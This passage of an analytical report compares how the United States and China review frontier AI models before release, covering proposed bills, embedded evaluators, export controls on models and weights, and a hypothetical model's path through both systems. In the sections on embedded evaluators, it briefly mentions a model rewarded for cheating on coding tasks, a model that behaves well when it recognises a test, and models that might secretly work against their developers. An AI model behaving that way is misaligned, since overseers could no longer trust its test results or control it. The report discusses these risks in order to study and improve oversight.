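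Narrower bills include Josh Gottheimer's on compulsory NSA reviews and the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The breach involved an unreleased model in a test, so the act might not have applied to it.

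### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who arrives shortly before launch sees a finished model and has to trust the company's account of how it was developed. The SAFE AI Act would reduce this problem by placing government evaluators inside companies, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposes a similar arrangement with independent evaluators.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on each frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model.

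Suppose a developer's training accidentally rewarded a model for cheating on coding tasks. An evaluator who tested only the final model might miss this, especially if the model behaved well when it recognised a test. An evaluator who could also read the training records and talk to the engineers would be more likely to notice. They could also check whether staff had begun using the model before its safety tests were complete.

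Amodei compares the idea to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. But access does not ensure that supervisors will get problems fixed in time. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse concluded that supervisors had found some of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. An evaluator invited by a company lacks bank supervisors' legal powers and can only advise, publish or leave.

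Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to study, among other things, whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

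Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the project but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

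On 30 November Amodei proposed putting embedded evaluators into law, as one of five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, compulsory testing and auditing, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a rule that capabilities must not advance faster than safeguards. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would do the testing, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The government could block a model's training or deployment if it crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

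The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days. A company that waits alone falls behind its competitors, which helps explain why Amodei wants a law. But the difference between the two waits also shows how far a safety-minded company's voluntary measures can fall short of what it thinks everyone should do.

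### Should review be compulsory?

Schiff bases his case for compulsory rules on this competition. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he argues that companies that put safety first risk falling behind, so voluntary commitments are hard to keep. A common rule removes some of that disadvantage, at least among American companies. Amodei adds that a single company can endanger the public by retreating from its promises.

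*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that society usually lets companies take risks because courts and insurers can compensate the victims afterwards. Nobody could compensate the victims of a sufficiently large catastrophe, it says, so the government has to act beforehand. The article also says that Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. Bills that large would make it expensive to delay a model, however sincere the company's leaders were about safety.

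Trump mainly objects that strict rules would slow American companies and help China catch up. Amodei proposes tightening export controls at the same time, which would give American developers more room to be careful. Tighter controls would not help much if a Chinese company could match an American model without the restricted chips. But Trump's objection is weaker against some rules than others. Reporting an incident within 72 hours hardly slows a developer down, while waiting 90 days to use a new model for research could slow it considerably.

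House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that Congress should not rush. Licensing in particular calls for caution because a regulator needs a defensible standard for refusing a licence, and evaluators still have no agreed way to measure how safely an agent acts in the real world. A pass mark set before they agree might block a harmless model or, worse, give a dangerous one official approval.

This uncertainty weakens the case for a detailed licensing test more than the case for compulsory access. Evaluators need to study real models to develop good tests, and a government that sees only what companies volunteer will learn more slowly. Incident reporting and embedded evaluators would be useful even before anyone could set a reliable pass mark. So would an emergency power to stop a model, provided officials had to justify the order and the company could challenge it.

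Some critics think all of this is too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently. Casar responded to Amodei's November proposal by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei considers a ban or pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

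### What the November elections changed

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. They also cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate.

The new majority can hold hearings, demand documents and decide which bills reach a vote. Lieu, who sponsored the kill-switch bill, will join the House Democratic leadership. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced, but its sponsors will then have a much better chance of getting a vote.

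Passing a law will still be difficult. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. If every member voted and all Democrats were in favour, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to join them. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor.

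As of early December, Democratic lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas belonged in a final bill or whether federal law should override state rules, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Some incoming committee leaders were also lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees.

A bill on incident reporting, disclosure and outside audits has the best chance of passing. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already agreed on much of this. A bill that lets the government block a model's release is less likely to become law while Trump is president, unless another serious incident changes his mind or persuades many more Republicans to support it.

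The states may act sooner than the federal government. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Trump cannot veto a state law. More states could require audits, as Illinois does, or revive SB 1047's proposed ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. If they did, developers that now oppose federal rules might ask Congress for a single national standard.

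## How do open weights and export controls affect what may be released?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control who uses the model or how. This weakens both the Chinese and American reviews, which work best when a company runs the model on its own servers. In 2026 both governments turned to export controls, which can cover some releases that their other rules don't. In June the US Commerce Department used them to restrict two Anthropic models for about three weeks. In October two Chinese ministries proposed requiring export licences for the country's most advanced models but promised to approve open-weight releases almost automatically.

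### Why downloadable weights are hard to review

If testers find a dangerous ability after a developer has released a model's weights, the developer can change its own service within hours, but neither it nor a regulator can recall the copies that people have downloaded. Some users will also have removed the refusals from their copies, so the models in use may behave differently from the one that officials tested.

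Under China's Interim Measures, a developer that only posts model weights for download may not be providing a service to the public. In that case, whoever builds a public product with the model would have to file. Most leading Chinese developers also run chatbots, so they file anyway. But they could publish a model that they never offer as a service, and the Measures don't cover people who download it abroad.

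The US framework of August 2026 reportedly leaves out open-weight models. That gap is fairly small for American developers, whose strongest models are closed, but much larger for Chinese models, which Americans can download whether or not a US agency has examined them. California's SB 53 applies to both open-weight and closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but no released Chinese model was thought to have reached that figure by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

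### The export order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models. The executive order that President Trump had signed ten days earlier left the department's export powers unchanged, so the licence requirement did not conflict with it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the directive, known as an "is-informed" letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department usually controls exports through published lists, but an is-informed letter imposes a licence requirement on one company, immediately and without public consultation. In 2022 the department used such letters to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China.

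The letter to Anthropic covered any transfer of the models to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including the company's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented for the government to control access to a model as well as the model itself. The export rule came close to a ban on public release because a company that offers a public chatbot does not normally know its users' nationalities, so it cannot easily exclude every foreigner and still serve everyone else.

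聯合新聞網's *陸AI模型獲評世界第1 並列美巨頭衝擊矽谷* reports that in late June, officials were still considering whether to allow the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Z.ai had released its open-weight GLM-5.2 on 17 June, and it ranked alongside Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models on a general index. GLM-5.2 was a weaker substitute for Anthropic's models at hacking, but foreigners who lost access to those models could soon download a strong Chinese one.

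By 30 June the department had authorised Anthropic to release its models to specific trusted partners. A Shenzhen government trade bulletin of 6 July lists the order's revocation among that week's news.

### Is this a licensing regime in practice?

MacCarthy (2026) argues in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that the United States now has a "de-facto licensing regime", in which officials use export controls to decide which models to allow for public use, which to limit to approved users and which to ban. One motive was the suspicion that Chinese groups could use American models to attack critical infrastructure in the United States.

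The Anthropic case supports part of this claim. Officials stopped foreigners from using two models, then allowed access partner by partner, much as a licensing authority would. But the order applied to one company and lasted about three weeks. OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 later that month, but it did so at the administration's request, not under any known export order.

The government's power over closed models is closer to an emergency power than to a licensing regime. The government can use it at short notice, whereas a licensing regime would normally have a published standard and a procedure that applied to every developer. Revoking one letter did not remove that power, and developers know that the department could send another. This may help explain why companies agree to reviews they could legally refuse.

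An export order does not stop a company's American staff from using a model internally, and US export rules generally do not apply to technology that is already public. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a general control on the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

### What Announcement No. 48 does now

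China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48 on 16 October 2026. It contains a proposal that is not yet law and a registration requirement that took effect the same day.

The proposal would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Jincheng Tongda & Neal count six AI technologies that companies could not export and 17 that they could export only with a licence. The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal, so the new licence requirements do not yet apply.

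The registration duty will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and must also register exports that it had started but not finished by 16 October. The duty applies when a company:

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad
- licenses someone abroad to use technology held in China
- comes under foreign ownership or control, along with its technology
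- exports in some other way that the ministry later specifies.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal cite the licensing of model weights as an example of the second case. ChinaTalk connects the third case with Manus, the agent company that Meta agreed to buy in December 2025. Manus had already moved to Singapore, but under the proposed rules such a move would not free a company from Chinese export control.

Unlike a licence, which grants permission to export, registration only notifies the commerce ministry. The ministry told reporters that it wanted to understand demand for these exports and guard against risks. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with a temporary registration system, and thinks Beijing is collecting data before it settles the final rules.

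The ministry defends the controls mainly on security grounds, saying that malicious groups could use some AI tools to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries or core government systems, and that the state must keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk sees the controls on frontier models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property. The draft suggests both motives, because some entries cover hacking tools while others cover any sufficiently large model, even if it is harmless.

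The prohibited technologies include AI that generates malicious code and changes it to avoid detection, if it meets set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting AI that helps people find software flaws would require a licence if the AI met certain benchmarks, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). These entries would be China's nearest equivalent to a binding limit on a dangerous capability, but they would restrict only exports, so a company could still build and use such tools in China.

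Other entries depend on training data. Companies could not export models that were trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and that provide services. They would need a licence to export models trained on "important data", the next category down. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exemption if important data make up no more than 0.1% of the total and the company meets several safety conditions, and another if the data are lawfully public. These rules could apply even if the data never left China, because a company might export a model trained on them.

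### The three tests for model weights

A model's weights would need an export licence if the model met any of three criteria. The last column uses ChinaTalk's figures, which draw on estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

| Test | Threshold | Chinese models over it by 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | At least 10²⁶ operations | None; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Size | At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
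| "Global leading" capability | In the world's top ten on a public evaluation | Unclear, but potentially many |

The licence requirement would also cover important saved versions from training, source code, the model's architecture and methods for training it or running it faster. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the size test applies to models trained on important data. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat model size and important training data as separate entries, so on their reading a large model would need a licence whatever its training data.

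The computation test uses the same figure as SB 53, but the size test matters more in China for now. Chinese developers have less computing power and often use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the model works on each token (a short piece of text). A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters active for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. The name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion active ones. To reach 10²⁶ operations, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens. If all its parameters were active, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough.

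Developers could avoid the size test by building a model with just under 2 trillion parameters, but this would become harder as their models grew. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba said in September it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

The third test gives officials the most discretion. The draft refers to evaluations by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms, but does not name them. A model could meet the test on overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or something else. A cheap, popular model far from the frontier might therefore need a licence, as might a model ranked among the ten safest. Akin notes that the test uses a model's ranking at the time of export, so a model that needed no licence when its developer began preparing the release could need one by launch day.

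None of the three tests measures danger directly. A huge model would need a licence even if it was poor at hacking, while a smaller model that was good at hacking might meet none of them and fall only under the separate entries on cyber tools.

### Does publishing weights count as an export?

Publishing the weights of a model that passes one of the tests apparently counts as an export. The commerce ministry's answers list open-sourcing among the technology exports that would get "automatic licences" and similar help, so a company could go ahead almost as soon as it reported the export. The ministry also says the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain, so the first publication would be an export, but later downloads of the same weights would not.

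The draft and the ministry's answers treat other ways of supplying a restricted model differently:

| How the model reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software service | Not an export of the model |
| In a lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
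| On a foreign customer's servers | Export, normally needing a licence |
| Through publication of the weights | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| As a copy of weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

An automatic licence would be a small burden, but officials would learn about a release before it happened and could later make the procedure stricter without a new law. Akin notes that the ministry has not published all the details, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to rely on the exemptions before the final rules are in force.

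The rules are less clear about models that are good at hacking. Automatic licences would be available only for restricted technologies, so a model covered by the ban on malicious-code tools could not get one. The ban may be meant for specialised tools, but a general-purpose model can also write malware. The exemption for public technology covers every AI entry, so a developer could avoid the problem by publishing before the rules took effect. ChinaTalk sees a similar incentive for developers to release very large models quickly.

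### What Chinese developers have done since

Chinese developers have continued to publish model weights. On 22 October, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for open-sourcing models and authorising their use abroad. MiniMax confirmed that it had registered some recent and forthcoming models, according to 联合早报's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. At least one developer therefore treats an open-weight release as something to register.

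The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this "approval", but the current rule requires only registration. It is also unclear why DeepSeek registered, since ChinaTalk found that none of its models had more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek may have been concerned about the top-ten test or preparing a larger model.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). So far, the announcement has not stopped a leading Chinese company from publishing a leading model.

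### Does Beijing want its best models closed?

In July, MacCarthy wrote that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and limited to approved users. The October draft does not go that far and makes special provision for open-source releases. President Xi had called for countries to encourage open source in his speech at the World AI Conference in July.

Some Chinese developers nonetheless show signs of greater caution. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have released models with weaker offensive hacking abilities and better defensive ones. Alibaba also launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

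It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the government. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights and a week after Announcement No. 48. It could hardly have filtered the training data and trained the model in that week. But it may have known about the changes in advance, since the commerce ministry says it had already consulted major companies, and Yuyuantantian says the revision had been under way since the first half of the year. Alibaba has a commercial reason to keep its flagship closed, since customers then have to pay Alibaba to use it. It had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, long before the draft.

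The draft gives companies a mild incentive to close their models. A developer that sells access through an API would need no export licence, while one that publishes the weights would have to report the release and depend on the ministry's continued goodwill. The evidence suggests that Beijing wants to be able to hold back particular models, especially those good at hacking, but not that it has decided to end open releases.

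### Restrictions on each other's models

Chinese users have little official access to American models. In mid-July, MacCarthy wrote that China had approved none of them and that American companies did not officially allow access from China. Apple's AI features for phones, however, completed filing that month. Many Chinese researchers and companies used American models through overseas proxies, and the authorities tolerated this. But they had recently become stricter about Anthropic, telling users to uninstall its products and citing flaws that could allow American surveillance.

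US restrictions on Chinese models mainly concern government use. The Defense Department and some other agencies ban the models from their systems, and some state attorneys general want Congress to extend the ban to all government devices. Two House committees have investigated the security risks, and the State Department has told embassies to warn other countries about Chinese models. MacCarthy lists several legal routes to a wider ban, including emergency economic powers and rules for critical infrastructure or federal contractors.

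A wider ban would affect many American businesses. Airbnb reportedly uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and Perplexity, Cursor and DoorDash also use Chinese models. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most companies to switch models, so the share across the economy may be much lower.

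The security case for a ban depends on how people use a model. Someone who types a question into DeepSeek's app sends it to a Chinese company. An American company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers doesn't have to send any data to China, but the model may still contain a backdoor or be easy to hijack. CAISI found DeepSeek's 2025 models much easier to hijack than American ones, but GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack CAISI tried. A ban on all Chinese models would cover GLM-5.2 too, even though security testing could distinguish it from the DeepSeek models.

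MacCarthy suggests allowing cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to host foreign open models only if the models have passed a US safety certification. This would make casual use of an uncertified model harder, but it would not remove existing copies or stop a determined attacker from using a foreign site.

### Should developers publish the weights of powerful models?

Supporters of open weights argue that they let outsiders inspect models properly. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models on its own servers, whereas British and American testers could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 while Moonshot was hosting it. But ChinaTalk points out that developers who release weights usually keep their training data and code private, which makes it harder to find a backdoor or explain where a fault came from.

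Open models can also help defenders. A bank can use one to search its own software for flaws without sending the code to another company or being on a developer's list of trusted partners. Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights, according to Ding and Anderson. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos keeps that model away from most attackers, but also from small organisations that were overlooked in the selection.

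Wide access has economic benefits too. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that open weights give businesses more control over their data, costs and choice of servers. They also protect users from sudden political decisions. The June order showed that Washington could cut foreigners off from an American model overnight. China's proposed rules could delay the next open model, but copies people already have would keep working.

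Those who favour limits point out that criminals get the same benefits. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. The attacks show that the danger is real, but not how much the model helped, since the hackers might have managed with other tools. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, expects models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological abilities, to become strong enough to do harm.

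Keeping a model closed may only delay the danger it poses. CAISI found a four-month gap for GLM-5.2's hacking ability. If that gap is typical, defenders have about four months after a new closed model appears to fix the flaws it can find before attackers can download a similar model. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 gave some defenders extra time.

Four months' warning, like the 30 days of the US review, is much less useful against biological weapons, so the case for withholding weights is stronger for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Neither the US review nor China's three tests for weights would directly identify such a model.

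## What would happen to the same model in each country?

If a new model were unusually good at hacking, China could stop its launch but might never test that ability. American officials would probably test the model's hacking ability if the developer agreed, but their review gives them no power to stop the launch.

In this invented example, a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the threshold in both California's SB 53 and China's draft export rules. The model is very good at finding software flaws. The developer plans to release it as a chatbot and through a paid API on 1 March 2027, and to publish the weights on 1 April.

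In the first case, the developer is a large California company that has a testing agreement with CAISI and has signed the White House accord. In the second, it is based in Beijing. The rules are those of early December 2026, plus the New York and Illinois laws that take effect on 1 January. The Chinese case is less realistic because the largest known Chinese training run by October 2026 had used only about a tenth as much computation.

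### During training

SB 53 applies to the California company as soon as it begins a training run of this size. The company must have a published safety framework and send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks from using the model internally. But no official has the right to examine the model. The company may ask the federal government whether the unfinished model counts as a covered frontier model under Executive Order 14409. Outsiders cannot predict the answer because the threshold is classified.

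Under the accord, the company also has an internal monitoring team and an outside auditor. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the company was due to announce by the end of 2026 how it would stop models from getting into other systems "in unexpected ways". The company chooses these controls and decides whether a bad result should stop training. The public can read the company's safety framework but may not know that the model exists.

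In Beijing, no special duties depend on the size of the training run. Because the company plans to offer a public service, it must use lawful data and train its annotators. Its own ethics committee may review the research, and regulators can ask about the data later. At this stage, nobody outside the company has to test the model, and the public gets no information about it.

In both countries, employees could use the model to search for software flaws for months before any official saw it.

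### Before launch

The Beijing company cannot launch the chatbot until the CAC accepts its filing. Filing takes two months on average in Beijing, so the company would need to apply by 1 January. If filing took six months, the longest published estimate, the company would have needed to apply by 1 September 2026.

The company carries out the security assessment, then officials run their own tests. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in the ChinaTalk podcast episode *China’s Mythos Moment* that developers give the CAC accounts and API access but have not historically had to hand over the weights. He also says the required tests do not cover hacking, so officials might not learn how good this model is at finding flaws.

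Officials can still make demands beyond the published tests. Sheehan says that during a campaign against AI abuses, the CAC made the developer MiniMax add safeguards against generating malicious code. The CAC might demand the same for this model if it knew what the model could do. But no published rule specifies how well such safeguards must work, and the public would not see the test results.

In the United States, the timing of the review depends on when the company plans to give the model to trusted partners. If it plans to do so on 1 February, the government could have access from 2 January. CAISI could test a version with weakened safeguards for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the NSA could run its classified hacking tests. The Congressional Research Service warns that a review might miss risks if it is too short or if developers decline to take part. It adds that participating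 developers may face harder questions about the model's design and training data.

The model may also fall outside the testing framework, which leaves out open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The company plans a closed service in March and open weights in April, and the framework's text is secret, so it is unclear whether the model would qualify. If the planned release of the weights exempts it, the model would avoid a review because of a decision that makes it harder to control. CAISI could still test it under its separate agreement with the company.

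A bad result would not block the launch. Officials could ask the company to limit access, as they did with GPT-5.6, and the company might feel unable to refuse. The public would probably learn about the review only if the company or an official mentioned it.

### Launch and the release of the weights

On 1 March, the California company must publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and explains how much outside evaluators were involved. The company writes the report, so it may contain few details about hacking. The Beijing company must display its filing number and label the model's output. The CAC adds the service to its public list, but without test scores.

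Both companies can normally sell API access abroad. China's draft export rules would not cover these sales because no restricted technology leaves the country, according to etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術，確保AI處於人類控制之下* (2026).

The Beijing company may have to register the release before publishing the weights on 1 April if Announcement No. 48's temporary registration system is still in force. If the draft has become law without changes, the model will probably need an export licence because of the amount of computation used to train it, but an open-weight release would get one almost automatically.

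If the model can also write disguised code to exploit the flaws it finds, it might fall under the draft's ban on exporting malicious-code tools, which allows no automatic licence. The commerce ministry might then have to judge an ability that the CAC had never tested.

The California company needs no federal approval to publish its weights. The Commerce Department might try to block publication with an export order like the one it sent Anthropic in June 2026. That order concerned closed models, so it is unclear whether a similar one could stop a company from publishing weights.

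### The next six months

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak in May that makes the chatbot write working attacks, but nobody has yet used it to cause harm. The Beijing company must stop any illegal output, correct the model and report the problem. Regulators can inspect the service and, in a serious case, suspend it. The California company may not have to report anything, because state law generally requires a report only when there has been actual harm.

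But the federal government could react much more strongly than its voluntary review suggests. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the June order was a response to ways of jailbreaking its models. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models. It still shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

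The government published neither the order nor its reasons. According to Just Security, the most likely legal basis is a 2018 export-control law that allows such orders for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. An American company that has gone through the voluntary review could still suddenly lose most of its market.

Neither government could recall the weights. If criminals used a downloaded copy to shut down a hospital and patients died, the California company might have to report the incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. A Chinese hospital would normally have up to four hours to report a serious cyberattack, but the Chinese developer's duty to report is less clear if it only published the weights.

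On 1 September 2027, six months after the model's launch, Illinois's first compulsory audits will still be months away. China's mandatory standard for agents is due that December.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A service for the public, whatever its size. Draft export rules add thresholds for computation, size, ranking and some hacking tools. | State laws: 10²⁶ operations. Federal review: a classified hacking threshold. |
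| **Legal force** | Filing and export registration are binding. The new export licences are still a draft. | State laws are binding. Federal review is voluntary. |
| **Risks tested** | 31 risks, mostly in the model's answers. No published hacking test. | Hacking, plus biological and chemical risks under CAISI's agreement. No known federal test for loss of control. |
| **Tester** | The developer, then the authorities. | The developer, and federal agencies if it agrees. |
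| **Timing** | Before launch; filing takes about two to six months. | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. The full timetable is unpublished. |
| **Power to block** | The CAC can withhold acceptance. The draft could also block some exports of weights. | None in the review. An export order can cut off foreign users. |
| **Publication** | The service's name and filing number, but no scores. | The developer's safety framework and report. No federal findings on new American models. |
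| **Duties after release** | Labels, complaints, action on illegal output, and a new assessment after important updates. | Incident reports, and audits in Illinois from 2028. |

### Has Washington adopted China's pre-release check?

Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (2026) argues that Washington has moved toward China's practice of evaluating AI models before deployment, and that both governments want to see powerful models earlier because enforcement after release may come too late. By the time the article appeared in May, all five major American developers were giving the government early access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

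The argument grew stronger after the June order created a second review and the government took part in deciding who could use GPT-5.6. Like MacCarthy and Thierer, the analyst Dean Ball and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, call the result de facto licensing.

This describes the pressure on the largest companies well, but it overstates how similar the two systems are. A Beijing company breaks the law if it launches its chatbot without filing, while the California company can still launch if it refuses the federal review. Forbes also stresses that China's checks are tied to state control of information, while the American ones concern national security.

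China's system has changed too, although observers disagree about the direction. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes a simple registration system that turned into licensing as regulators began to withhold approval. Sheehan says that approvals were essentially licences in 2023 and have since become more like registration. Both may be right, because Loesel describes how the system began and Sheehan describes how it has developed since. The 1,245 services on the CAC's list support Sheehan's view that approval has become more routine, although the CAC can still refuse a filing.

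The two countries might therefore be moving closer together, with American reviews becoming harder to refuse and Chinese approvals easier to get, though their tests have converged much less.

The United States could also set up a regulator very different from the CAC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed one that would give AI companies a large say in safety reviews, much as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does for American brokers.

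### Could China add capability tests?

Sheehan expects Beijing to add cyber tests to its existing process, and he thinks Beijing is better prepared than Washington was. Chinese companies already know which regulator receives their test results. In the United States, officials spent months working out whether the Commerce Department, CAISI or the NSA should be in charge.

Sheehan thinks that if a Chinese model suddenly reached the level of Mythos, the government would get access first, then selected companies, and finally everyone else. Kevin Xu, who writes the technology newsletter Interconnected, also expects a delay while banks and operators of public infrastructure fix their flaws. This would resemble Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, but the state would be in control.

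Adding the tests would be harder than adding another list of questions. API access is enough to check how a chatbot answers users, but a proper hacking test needs a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The CAC would therefore have to demand more access than it usually gets, or rely on results from developers and state laboratories.

Chinese officials might also find it hard to decide when a model was safe enough. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a set of fictional scenarios, describes regulators who keep testing a model because nobody wants the blame for a dangerous release. They approve the model only when they see American models pulling further ahead. A company in that position might wait much longer than the 30 days allowed by the American order.

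The safeguards required of MiniMax suggest that the Chinese approach to hacking is starting to change, but China's most detailed proposal on hacking is still the draft export rules, which apply only to what leaves the country.

### Would pre-release review give the government power over speech?

Loesel, who works at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a government able to delay a product can demand other concessions. It might begin by asking for safeguards against cyberweapons, and a later administration could demand that a company explain why its model disagreed with federal policy.

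China uses the same filing process to screen for fraud, discrimination and political dissent, which shows that a review of AI models can also be used for censorship. But this is weak evidence that a narrow security review will turn into censorship, because Chinese regulators controlled online speech long before chatbots existed and their generative AI rules included "socialist core values" from the start.

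Two recent US government actions are more worrying. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026 after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", according to Tom's Hardware. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of political neutrality. Together, these actions show that the government is willing to punish a developer over its policies and to set conditions on what models say, although neither was part of a pre-release review.

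Loesel would avoid this danger by having companies voluntarily share new models with CAISI a few weeks before launch. The June order created a similar arrangement, but the GPT-5.6 launch showed that officials can still influence a release when sharing is voluntary. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because outsiders might never know if an official asked a company to change its model's political answers during an unpublished review.

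A compulsory review with strict limits could be safer for free speech than an informal one. Forbes recommends that Congress define which models and risks a review covers, set deadlines and require some public reporting, and lists appeal rights among the necessary protections. The law could also forbid reviewers to consider the political opinions in a model's answers. If reviewers did so anyway, an American company would have a strong First Amendment argument in court, but it might still give in quietly to avoid delaying an expensive launch.

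### Who gets access, and when?

Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that China's current rules and Dario Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators differ mainly in who gets access and when. China's rules give outside evaluators no continuing role inside a company.

Zhao's distinction is less sharp under current American law, because Amodei's proposal is not law either. In the hypothetical case, officials in both countries would probably first examine the model shortly before launch. Chinese officials could require access, while American officials would need the company's consent but might then get a version with fewer safeguards. Officials in the two countries would also look for different things, which matters as much as the timing.

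### Why are the systems different?

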